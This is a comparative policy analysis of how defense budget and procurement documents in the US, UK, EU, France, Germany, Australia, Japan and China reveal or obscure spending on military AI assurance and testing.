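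Replicator shows why the two forecasts can differ. DoD could count a drone as delivered once a unit received it, even if the unit still needed to know how the software behaved under jamming or what would happen if two drones lost contact. Officials gave Congress so little information that the Congressional Research Service warned of doubts about whether DoD had adequately analyzed the initiative's capabilities and costs. DoD may have tested the drones and classified the results, so the warning does not show that testing was poor, but the delivery figures cannot substitute for test results.

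The most useful advance sign of assurance is a specific test planned for a specific system. In the R&D budget books, this would usually appear in an R-4 schedule, alongside a test organization or contract in the R-3. A scheduled test can still be delayed or scaled back, so later evidence has to show which version the testers examined, under what conditions, and how often it failed.

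## What can be learned from British defense spending documents?

British budget documents show about £3.6 billion for AI and autonomy in the equipment budget over four years, but no figure for AI assurance. Most of them break spending down only by large program or broad category. The United Kingdom is more open about its rules. Since 2024, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) has had a public directive on how its staff must assure military AI, but the directive has no visible budget.

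### Why there is no British R-2

DoD writes an R-2 for every research line because Congress can raise or cut each one, whereas the House of Commons approves the MOD's money in a few very large sums. For example, Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 4th March 2026* (2026) records that MPs considered a motion to authorize up to £21,545,924,000 in further resources for the ministry's "current purposes" in the year ending March 31. Ministers decide how to divide the money, and MPs cannot add to it because only the government can propose spending. Officials therefore have little reason to defend each research project in writing.

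The government makes its formal spending request in the Supply Estimates. According to its contents list, HM Treasury's *Main Supply Estimates 25-26* (2025) devotes 16 pages to defense, about half the length of DARPA's 2019 exhibit for a single program element.

A memorandum to the Commons Defence Committee gives more detail on the request. For 2026–27 the MOD asked for £65.1 billion, including £3.6 billion for R&D, up 5.7 percent, according to Beyond the Vote's *Ministry of Defence Main Estimate Memorandum 2026-27* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks Parliament. At the exchange rate of late October 2026, the R&D figure is about $4.8 billion, slightly less than DARPA's request for fiscal 2027. The official memorandum, which the Defence Committee published on April 29, 2026, is the better source for exact figures.

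The Estimate may become more detailed. In April 2026 the MOD's top civil servant promised to give the committee fuller breakdowns well ahead of the 2027–28 request, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). But a finer breakdown of a £65 billion budget would probably still be far too coarse to show a single research program.

### What the main documents show

| Document | What it covers | Main figure | Closest it comes to AI assurance |
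|---|---|---|---|
| Main Supply Estimate | Money the MOD asks Parliament to approve | £65.1 billion for 2026–27 | R&D as a whole |
| Annual report and accounts | Money the MOD has spent | £60.2 billion in 2024–25 | Spending by the whole department |
| Strategic Defence Review, 2025 | Policy pledges | 10 percent of the equipment budget for novel technology | AI as one of several technologies |
| Defence Investment Plan, 2026 | Planned spending | £297.7 billion over four years | "AI and autonomy" |

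The Ministry of Defence's accounts are the best British evidence of money spent, because an outside auditor checks them. The *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) went to the Commons in July 2026, less than four months after the financial year ended. The chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, said the auditor had qualified his opinion of the 2024–25 accounts on two issues, according to Beyond the Vote's transcript (2026). Beyond the Vote's *MoD follow-up Spring 2026* (2026) reports that the committee later criticized the ministry for £6.1 billion of assets without adequate supporting records. If the ministry cannot fully document its assets, outsiders have little reason to expect a reliable figure for something as loosely defined as AI assurance.

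### Is the Defence Investment Plan still in force?

The Defence Investment Plan is the closest British equivalent to a budget book. The MOD had promised it for autumn 2025 but published it on June 30, 2026. Three weeks later the country had a new prime minister and a new defence secretary (Thomas, 2026, *UK Government makes history with new Defence Secretary*). The government's web page for *The Defence Investment Plan* now labels it as dating from the previous government.

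As of early December 2026, the new government still seems to be following the plan, although individual programs could lose money. On October 28, finance minister John Healey said that "reprioritization" in other departments would fill a £4.7 billion gap in the plan, according to Defense News' *UK's Healey says government will fill defense plan gap by 'reprioritizing'* (2026). In late November, the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, reviewed it as the MOD's current plan. *Affordability of the Defence Investment Plan*, the office's report, concludes that the plan provides a foundation for carrying out the Strategic Defence Review but that the MOD has not yet resolved how to deal with emerging cost pressures.

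The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) describes its figures as "indicative rather than precise cost estimates" and warns that the department may defer, change or cancel programs. Its total for 2026–27 is £68.3 billion, £3.2 billion more than the April Estimate, probably because the government added money to the defense budget after it had prepared the Estimate. If so, the department will have to ask Parliament for the difference later in the year.

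### The pledge on novel technology

The government has promised to spend at least 10 percent of the equipment budget on novel technology, starting in 2026–27. The plan reports progress by category, in millions of pounds.

| Category | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and autonomy | 380 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,300 |
| Uncrewed systems | 330 | 340 | 220 | 160 |
| Novel weapons | 280 | 330 | 350 | 350 |
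| Cyber | 150 | 220 | 230 | 190 |
| Space | 30 | 80 | 110 | 200 |
| Other | 910 | 890 | 980 | 1,100 |
| **Total** | **2,100** | **2,600** | **3,100** | **3,200** |
| Share of equipment procurement | 12% | 12% | 15% | 16% |

AI and autonomy grows from 18 to 41 percent of the total, which is good evidence of where the MOD wants its equipment budget to go. The increase doesn't show much about assurance, because the first row could combine the costs of building and testing a system.

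The categories are also hard to check. The largest over the four years is "Other", at £3.9 billion. The categories for AI and autonomy and for uncrewed systems total £4.6 billion, but the MOD promises "over £5bn" for autonomous systems elsewhere in the plan, so it must be using at least two definitions.

The denominator may have changed as well. The pledge refers to the "Equipment Programme budget", while the table gives shares of "Equipment Procurement". If the programme budget also includes the cost of supporting equipment already in service, the true first-year share is lower than 12 percent. The MOD wrote the pledge, chose the categories and announced that it had met the target, so an independent check would be useful.

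### Research money at Dstl and UK Defence Innovation

Most British government research on AI assurance for the military probably involves the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's research agency. The plan includes £2.1 billion for core science and technology over four years, an average of £525 million a year, and a separate £580 million for Dstl's buildings and facilities. The plan does not break down the research money by subject. Dstl's annual report and accounts are the next place to look for named programs.

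UK Defence Innovation, an agency the MOD launched in July 2025, has a protected budget of £400 million a year to get commercial technology to the armed forces quickly. A unit that receives a new AI tool within weeks has little time to find its faults, so this work needs assurance, but the plan includes no separate sum for assurance.

Together these three items average about £1.1 billion a year, roughly 30 percent of the R&D figure in the Estimate. The definitions may differ, but much of the rest probably pays for development inside equipment programs. Private companies do most of the defense R&D that the government funds, according to WiredGov's *Research and development (R&D) for UK defence*, a repost of a parliamentary research briefing. Much of the evidence about whether British military AI works is therefore probably in contractors' files.

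### Contracts, questions and audits

Researchers can find more detail than these totals give by starting with contracts. A notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, normally names the buyer, describes the work and gives an estimated value and dates. The value is often a ceiling for several years of work, so it needs adjusting before it is added to a yearly total. The MOD can also keep some contracts off the site for national security reasons. Work on AI assurance is hard to find among the rest because the department has signed more than 1,400 major contracts since July 2024, and assurance may be one task within a much larger job.

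Members of Parliament can ask the MOD how much it spends on AI assurance. A written answer would provide an official figure, unlike a keyword count. But the department would choose what counts as AI assurance, and it can decline to answer if finding the figure would cost too much. The question would therefore be more useful if it named a program and a year and covered research, testing and staff separately.

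Committees can press officials harder. The Public Accounts Committee (2026) put 92 questions about the Investment Plan to four senior officials on July 16, about two weeks after the plan was published. The officials included the permanent secretary, who answers to Parliament for the MOD's spending, and the head of procurement. The committee also invites written evidence from the public before hearings, so a researcher who finds an unexplained AI program can suggest that MPs ask about it.

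The National Audit Office is most useful for testing whether plans are realistic. Its review of *The Equipment Plan 2023–2033* found that forecast costs exceeded the ten-year budget by £16.9 billion, whereas a year earlier they had been £2.6 billion below it. A change that large is a reason to treat any British ten-year figure for AI with caution. The MOD then stopped publishing the Equipment Plan. In January 2026 the chairs of two Commons committees complained that there had been no update since December 2023, according to Beyond the Vote's *Joint letter from Defence and PAC Chairs to Ministry of Defence* (2026). They also complained that the Major Projects Report had ended in 2015.

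### Tracing one program upward

The Investment Plan has enough detail to trace one AI program, Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery), part of the way into the budget. The MOD announced the taskforce in June 2026 to get AI to the armed forces faster, and the taskforce reports directly to the head of the military. One of its four main areas of work is building AI that processes intelligence quickly "with a high degree of assurance". This work comes closer to AI assurance than any other funded item in the plan's AI chapter, but it is still mainly about building a capability, and only part of the money would go to checking the result.

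| Level | Amount over four years | Link to the level below |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence project | Not published | – |
| Taskforce RAID | £100 million | Stated in the plan |
| Four named AI investments | £300 million | Stated in the plan |
| Digital systems | £7.5 billion | Possible |
| Defence Investment Plan | £297.7 billion | Stated in the plan |

If the taskforce divided its money equally, the intelligence project would get £25 million, or about £6 million a year, but the MOD may divide it differently. The work will run in sprints of six to nine months, so priorities could change several times before 2030.

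It is unclear which larger budget line contains the £300 million. The plan's summary of spending has rows for land, sea, air, space and other areas, but none for AI. The taskforce plausibly falls under digital systems, a row totaling £7.5 billion. The two digital programs listed under that row add up to £7.3 billion, and the remaining £200 million matches the plan's combined figure for Taskforce RAID and Project FRONTIER, another AI program.

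The match could easily be a coincidence. Because the MOD rounded its figures, the real gap could be anywhere from about £50 million to £350 million. Other parts of the plan have gaps too. The maritime total, for example, is £2.3 billion higher than the combined cost of the programs listed under it. It is also unclear how much of the taskforce's money counts toward the £3.6 billion for AI and autonomy.

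The Estimate doesn't help with the last step, because it gives only one figure for R&D and the taskforce may not count as R&D at all. An American reader could use DARPA's R-2A to trace a named program to its project, program element and appropriation in a few minutes.

Spending on research products can be even harder to trace. Dstl helped create a public set of discussion cards on the ethics of military AI for teams that develop AI for the MOD. The cards' *Supporting Resources* page describes them as part of an AI research project but gives no cost or contract number for it. The money probably came from the science and technology budget, but without those details readers cannot trace it through the accounts.

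### A duty to assure AI, without a budget for it

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) sets out its main policy on safe AI in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. The first part, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is a public directive. It covers robotic and autonomous systems as well as other software, according to *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a guide by the law firm Burges Salmon. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists five principles that the MOD's AI must follow: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The directive also deals with safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life. People who work with AI must have suitable qualifications and experience, as *Principles into Practice* explains.

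Each major organization in the MOD has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not public, so outsiders can read the general duties but not the full method that project teams use.

These duties come with no funding. Suppose two teams must each show that a drone's recognition software is reliable. One spends £2 million on independent trials in several climates, while the other spends £50,000 on a review of the supplier's own results. Both could report that they had followed the directive, and the public budget documents would look the same in either case.

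Officials were aware of the problem before the current version of the directive came out. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) state that "Responsible AI is not free" and list training, skills and technical assurance among the costs to include in budgets. The AI and science chapters of the 2026 Investment Plan give no separate sum for any of these. The MOD promises clear policy frameworks for dependable AI, also without a figure. Project teams may well be paying for assurance from their own budgets. That would be sensible, since they know their systems best, but assurance would then compete with every other cost when a project is late or over budget.

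The US DoD's budget books, by contrast, show what DARPA planned to spend on programs such as Assured Autonomy, but that funding did not oblige any weapon program to use the results. A duty like the one in JSP 936 should create demand for assurance tools, if projects have enough money to use them.

### Better and worse than the American books

British documents give a better view of the whole defense budget than American ones. The 81-page Investment Plan covers staff, buildings and equipment as well as research, so AI spending isn't left out just because it falls outside an R&D account. The plan also gives yearly figures for planned spending on AI and autonomy up to 2029–30, whereas DoD's fiscal 2026 budget had no projections for 2027. The MOD must report to Parliament every year on progress and changes to the plan, starting by July 2027. If those reports keep the same categories, AI spending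 will be much easier to follow over time.

The plan's main weakness is its lack of detail about individual projects. It usually gives one sum for four years, so a reader cannot tell whether Taskforce RAID will grow or shrink from year to year. Unlike an R-2A, it does not describe research tasks or explain changes from earlier budgets. It gives even less detail for the years after 2030, because the MOD has deliberately left some of the money unallocated.

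The rows in the plan's summary add up to about £262 billion, leaving £36 billion, or 12 percent of the total, uncategorized. The MOD attributes this to sensitive and operational costs, spending that cuts across categories, and assumptions about savings and delivery schedules. Unlike DoD, which lists a total for its classified research programs, the MOD combines secret work with accounting adjustments in this remainder.

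The MOD could publish more. In February 2026 its permanent secretary described the plan as a review of every budget line, starting from zero, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter dated 4th February from Permanent Secretary to Defcom and PAC Chairs* (2026). The MOD must therefore have much more detailed figures than it released, although they may not identify assurance separately either.

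## How do other countries' documents compare?

Outside the United States, the clearest budget entry for AI assurance is a 2025 European Union research topic on the robustness of military autonomous vehicles, which shares €54 million with a second topic. French budget documents name AI but combine its funding with that of other technologies. Germany, Australia and Japan publish detailed defense budgets, but none has an established figure for AI spending. China does not publish an itemized defense budget, so outsiders study its military's procurement notices instead.

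### France: AI inside a larger sum

The French government attaches an annual performance plan to each finance bill. The 2026 plan for defense divides the budget into numbered programs, each with objectives and performance indicators. Program 144 covers the defense ministry's forward planning and includes much of its early research.

French budgets give two totals for the same year. Commitment authority is the most a ministry may sign contracts for, and payment credits are the most it may pay out. For 2026, program 144 has €2.8 billion in commitment authority, up 27 percent, and €2.3 billion in payment credits, up 10.5 percent, according to the French Senate. Commitment authority is the closer match to the figures in the US R-1.

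The Senate puts payments for innovation at €1.4 billion, €127 million more than the year before. This money covers AI, listed without a separate figure, along with quantum technology, hypersonic weapons, robotics, space, and large demonstrators such as a spaceplane and an underwater drone. AI could account for most of the increase or none of it, and assurance would be a fraction of that unknown amount.

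Parliamentary reports are the next place to look for a figure. The French National Assembly finance committee's report on the 2026 defense budget has a subsection on AI, but it is only about one page long, compared with four pages for drones.

France also has a central military AI agency, AMIAD, which the defense ministry created on May 1, 2024, according to *Audition du directeur de l'agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD)* (2025), Theatrum Belli's repost of a parliamentary hearing. AMIAD coordinates the ministry's AI projects and connects the armed forces with the procurement agency and civilian researchers. A yearly figure for AMIAD would be a better guide to French AI spending than the innovation total, but it would still combine the costs of building and checking AI.

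Some French members of parliament have pushed for more money and more detail. They can raise one defense program's funding only by cutting another's, so one National Assembly amendment proposes taking €10 million (less than 1 percent of the innovation money) from program 144 to speed up the use of AI.

France plans military spending beyond the annual budget. A bill to update its military planning law would add €36 billion over 2026 to 2030, according to the French Senate (2026). In one amendment published by the French National Assembly, the sponsors complained that the bill had large sums for munitions, drones and vehicles but no line for AI in military command. Another amendment on the Assembly's website would require a yearly report, starting in 2027, on command AI spending and on experiments with the armed forces. Such a report could let readers compare spending with trials of the same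 systems. It is unclear whether the Assembly adopted either amendment.

### The European Defence Fund: an assurance topic with a price

The European Defence Fund (EDF) pays for defense R&D that companies and laboratories in several European countries do together. Each year the European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes a work program that divides the money among categories, each with one or more research topics. A companion document, such as the European Commission's *2026 call topic descriptions* (2025), explains what applicants have to do. The EDF states a purpose for each topic, much as DARPA does for each program, but often gives a sum only for a group of topics.

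The assurance topic in the European Commission's *EDF Calls for Proposals 2025* is "Risk, robustness and resilience for autonomous vehicles in military operations". It is in the cyber category, where it shares €54 million with a topic on better cyber defense operations, so it gets less than about 5 percent of the year's €1.065 billion. The Commission later announces the selected projects and the amount each will receive, and those figures are better evidence of the assurance topic's funding than assuming it gets half of the €54 million.

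A year later, the cyber category had shrunk to €14 million and a single topic, quantum-secured networks, according to the European Commission's *EDF Calls for Proposals 2026*. The robustness work probably hasn't ended, though. An EDF topic normally appears once, when the Commission invites applications, and the winning team then works for several years, so a chart of EDF topics by year shows when work starts. A DARPA program reappears in every budget book with a new figure, so a chart of DARPA components shows how much work is under way.

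At least two AI entries in the 2026 program could produce evidence about reliability. One is a technological challenge on AI for battlefield awareness, which the European Commission (2025) announced in December. In such a challenge, an organizer tests several teams' systems on the same problem under common conditions. The other entry combines AI with military simulation, and its aims include faster validation, according to Tiko Pro's *Modelling & simulation-supported AI framework for military decision-making and training*, a consultancy's copy of the call. Neither entry has an established budget of its own.

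The European Commission publishes a list of topics it might fund in later years, so that governments can coordinate their plans. A robustness topic on that list may never open for applications. Even the current program can change. The Commission adopted the 2026 program in December 2025, and its *EDF Work Programme 2026* (2025) page now also has files from February and an amendment from April 2026. Anyone quoting a sum should say which version it came from.

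### Germany, Australia and Japan: detailed budgets without an AI sum

These three countries drop out of the comparison of AI entries, though their documents are still worth knowing about.

Germany's defense budget is section 14 of the federal budget. In the federal government's draft budget for 2026 (*Entwurf zum Bundeshaushaltsplan 2026*), chapter 1404 covers defense research, development and testing. Title 551 01 in that chapter funds defense research and technology.

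The German parliament can go into much finer detail than that. In its changes to the 2026 budget, the Bundestag's budget committee added a binding note that allows up to €5.2 million for 2026, plus up to €23.6 million in commitments, for a project to make military land vehicles harder to detect. The committee could use a similar note to protect money for testing AI. The budget may have an AI entry elsewhere, perhaps under a project name that doesn't mention AI.

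Australia's main budget document is the Australian Department of Defence's annual *Portfolio Budget Statements*. The 2026 edition contains the department's strategic direction, resources, new budget measures and main cost categories. Its appendices list the top 30 products by maintenance and support, and the top five approved information technology projects. A small AI project would be unlikely to make either list. The 2025 edition also uses the abbreviation "nfp", for "not for publication", which is more helpful than a blank cell because the reader at least knows that a figure exists.

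The Australian Department of Defence's longer-term plan, the *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026), is arranged by military capability, with chapters on subjects such as command and control. AI could fall under several of these chapters.

Australia's research priorities reveal more about assurance than its budget tables do. In 2026 the government published a ten-year strategy for defense innovation, science and technology. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, describes it as an update to a strategy from two years earlier. The old strategy had a priority called "Trusted Autonomy". The new one calls it "autonomous systems" and adds AI as a separate priority, according to the Australian website EX2. The government may be funding the same research under the new name, even though a count of the word "trusted" in Australian documents will show a drop in 2026.

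Japan's Ministry of Defense publishes an overview of its budget request each summer and another of the final budget in winter. The overview of the 2026 request, *Progress and Budget in Fundamental Reinforcement of Defense Capabilities* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025), is organized around seven "pillars", one of which is unmanned defense. The final budget overview (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025) tracks progress in 15 categories under a five-year program that ends in fiscal 2027.

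AI is prominent in the Japanese defense ministry's latest budget request, for fiscal 2027. The ministry wants drones, AI and faster battlefield decisions, partly because it is short of personnel, Fortune (2026) reports. But the ¥8.9 trillion (about $55.6 billion) request is unusually provisional. Many items have no fixed amount yet, so the total will probably rise before the government settles the budget, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Eyes Record 8.9-T.-Yen Budget for FY 2027* (2026). If an AI project has no sum in August, the ministry could simply not have priced it yet, so the missing sum doesn't show that the ministry considers it unimportant.

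### China: procurement notices in place of a budget

China announces its total defense budget but says very little about how its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), divides it. According to *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 CSET study, the last year with a detailed breakdown was 2017, when equipment took 41 percent. The PLA advertises some of its purchases, and CSET has collected these notices in bulk. *Harnessed Lightning* used notices from 2020. For 2023 and 2024, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) studied contract awards, and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) studied requests for proposals.

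| Study | Period | AI-related notices | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harnessed Lightning* | April–November 2020 | 343 of 18,354 public equipment contracts | Average of $240,000 for the 205 with values |
| McFaul and colleagues | January 2023–December 2024 | 2,857 contract awards | $535.5 million for the 2,090 with values |
| Probasco and colleagues | January 2023–December 2024 | More than 9,000 requests for proposals | Mostly small budgets |

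A procurement notice can give specific numbers that a budget book probably wouldn't. Probasco and colleagues found a request for one system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, and another for a security system with over 1,000 cameras.

### What the notices show about testing and security

None of the three studies has a separate category for testing AI. *Harnessed Lightning* sorts its contracts into seven uses, the largest being intelligent and autonomous vehicles, with 121 contracts. It also cites a DoD scheme that divides autonomy research into four areas, one of which is testing and verification. Some Chinese test contracts could be listed under "simulation and training" or "other", so the missing category is weak evidence that the PLA was not buying tests.

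McFaul and colleagues count test and evaluation technologies as AI-related, but they do not report how many of the 2,857 awards were for them. Their search terms include the Chinese for "explainability", "adversarial training" and "malicious sample", so someone with access to the data could roughly count assurance contracts using the keyword methods that analysts apply to US budget books.

The most direct evidence is in requests for ordinary products. According to Probasco and colleagues, one request is for facial recognition with "anti-spoofing features", which protect against people who try to fool the camera. Another is for a deepfake detection system with four detection models and three benchmark datasets. These are small examples of work on robustness and measurement. Most of the other security requests in the study are about protecting networks, encryption and military bases, and have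 little to do with attacks on AI models.

Some requests also set performance targets. One type of camera needed an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million. To show this with 95 percent confidence, a supplier would need around 30 million independent trials without an error. Many of the PLA's requests allow only three to six months for the whole project, so the buyer may have to accept the supplier's own figure. A strict target is therefore better evidence that the PLA wants that level of performance than that anyone has verified it.

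In a 2024 study of Chinese specialists' writings, CSET found concern about the PLA's ability to develop trustworthy AI and about weak military standards and testing practices. At least some specialists in China therefore see the problem, even though the public notices include few test contracts.

### Why public notices are a biased sample

A quarter of the 66,207 notices in the full 2020 collection were confidential or secret. The share was 12 percent for contract awards but 52 percent for requirements, which describe technology the PLA needs. This makes assurance harder to study, because the public sample shows what the PLA bought better than it shows which technical problems the PLA wanted to solve.

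The PLA publishes requests partly to reach companies that have not worked with it before, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapon systems. State-owned weapon makers and military test centers can get their work through other channels. The public notices might therefore look the same whether China tests its most important AI weapons thoroughly or barely at all.

Notices can also disappear. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and the study omits references to individual documents because they are sensitive. McFaul and colleagues' data lacks a set of contracts from January to April 2023. By contrast, CSET posted the raw contract data for its 2020 study online, so other researchers can check that count.

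Chinese officials probably screened the notices only loosely for sensitive content before CSET copied them, at least in those years, because the collection includes requests for tools to track satellites and produce deepfakes. The screening may have become stricter since, which would make a later fall in the number of notices hard to interpret.

A request also does not show that a system worked or that anyone used it. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe notices from as late as 2026, including a March 2025 request for a cyber training range that would use Chinese language models for "intelligent attack". They acknowledge that such documents do not support broad claims about adoption. Their examples are also not a representative sample of what the PLA wants, because they chose them to argue for restricting chip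 exports.

### The countries side by side

| Place | Finest detail usually available | Stated purpose | How far ahead | AI or assurance entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Component, often one research program | Yes, with yearly plans | Usually four years past the request, by project | Assured Autonomy: $25.6 million requested for fiscal 2020 |
| United Kingdom | Named program | Brief | To 2029–30 | Taskforce RAID: £100 million over four years, mostly to build AI |
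| European Union | Research topic | Yes, in the topic text | Possible topics, without a commitment | Robustness of autonomous vehicles: part of €54 million in 2025 |
| France | Program and main areas within it | Objectives and indicators | To 2030, in the planning law | AI: part of €1.4 billion for innovation in 2026 |
| Germany | Budget title, sometimes one project | In notes to some titles | Limits on later commitments | Not established |
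| Australia | Largest projects and products | For broad programs | Three years past the budget year | Not established |
| Japan | Capability category, with example projects | Yes, by capability | Five-year program to fiscal 2027 | AI named in the 2027 request, no sum established |
| China | Single procurement notice | Often specific | None | AI contracts in 2023–24: about $256,000 on average |

### Why the totals cannot be compared

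The sums in the last column cover different things, so converting them to dollars would not make them comparable. CSET's attempt to compare Chinese and US spending shows how much the results depend on definitions. *Harnessed Lightning* estimates that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI and concludes that this is probably on par with the US military, which spent between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion in 2020.

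The US range excludes another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems, while the Chinese estimate is based on contracts for both AI and autonomy, 35 percent of which are for vehicles. Including those systems brings the US total to between $2.5 billion and $4.8 billion, well above the lower bound of the Chinese estimate. Neither comparison is obviously right, because many of the US systems are flown by remote control and may contain little AI.

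The Chinese figure is also much less certain than it looks. At the average price, the 343 AI contracts would be worth about $82 million, or $123 million if the PLA kept buying at the same rate for a full year. The published estimate is 13 times that full-year figure. It matches the PLA's equipment budget, about $86 billion, multiplied by the 1.9 percent of public contracts that involved AI. That calculation works only if AI contracts are as large as other contracts and secret purchases follow the same pattern as public ones. CSET calls the estimate a floor because it leaves out classified projects and much R&D. But if AI contracts are smaller than average, actual spending could be below the estimate.

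Definitions of R&D differ just as much. France's program 144 includes the work of a security service that protects the armed forces and the defense industry, so its total is too broad to measure research. The US RDT&E request for 2027 includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, much of it to buy and operate drones. Britain's £3.6 billion for AI and autonomy comes from the equipment budget. Ratios of AI spending to R&D spending would not be comparable across countries, because both figures cover different things in each country.

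Countries do not share a definition of assurance. British officials count staff training as a cost of responsible AI, while the narrower American examples are mostly technical research. If a French company tests a drone's software under its development contract, the cost goes into an equipment program, but similar work by the same company with European Defence Fund money may appear under a topic with "robustness" in the title. France would seem to be doing more assurance in the second case only because the money came from a different source.

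Governments also hide different parts of their spending. DoD puts 17 percent of its 2027 RDT&E request under classified programs, and the British investment plan leaves 12 percent of its total uncategorized for a mixture of reasons. The Chinese figure of a quarter is a share of notices, and those notices could account for a much larger or smaller share of the money. Correcting for secrecy would require knowing how much AI assurance is in each hidden part, and there is no reason to think it is the same everywhere.

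### Comparisons that still work

Readers can reasonably compare which problems governments name. The United States, the EU and China have all asked for work on making AI harder to fool, in DARPA's GARD program, the 2025 EDF topic and the PLA's anti-spoofing requests, respectively. This is good evidence that all three recognize the problem in some form. DARPA has gone further by naming harder research problems, such as mathematical guarantees for systems that learn.

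The problems a government names are much stronger evidence than the ones it leaves out. DARPA used 29 pages in 2019 to explain a single program element, while the French Senate's summary mentions AI once in a list. DARPA had far more room to mention explanation or formal verification, so their absence from the French list means very little. It would be fairer to compare documents of the same type, such as DARPA's solicitations and EDF topic texts, since funders use both to tell researchers what they want.

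Trends within one country are also usable if the categories stay the same. EDF topics can show when the Commission takes up a new problem. For China, McFaul and colleagues avoided the gap in their data by comparing May to December of 2023 with the same months of 2024. They found that AI-related awards rose from 1,039 to 1,249 and that the value of those awards rose by 12.5 percent, to $183.2 million. This is decent evidence that the PLA was publicly buying more AI, but not that it was buying more assurance.
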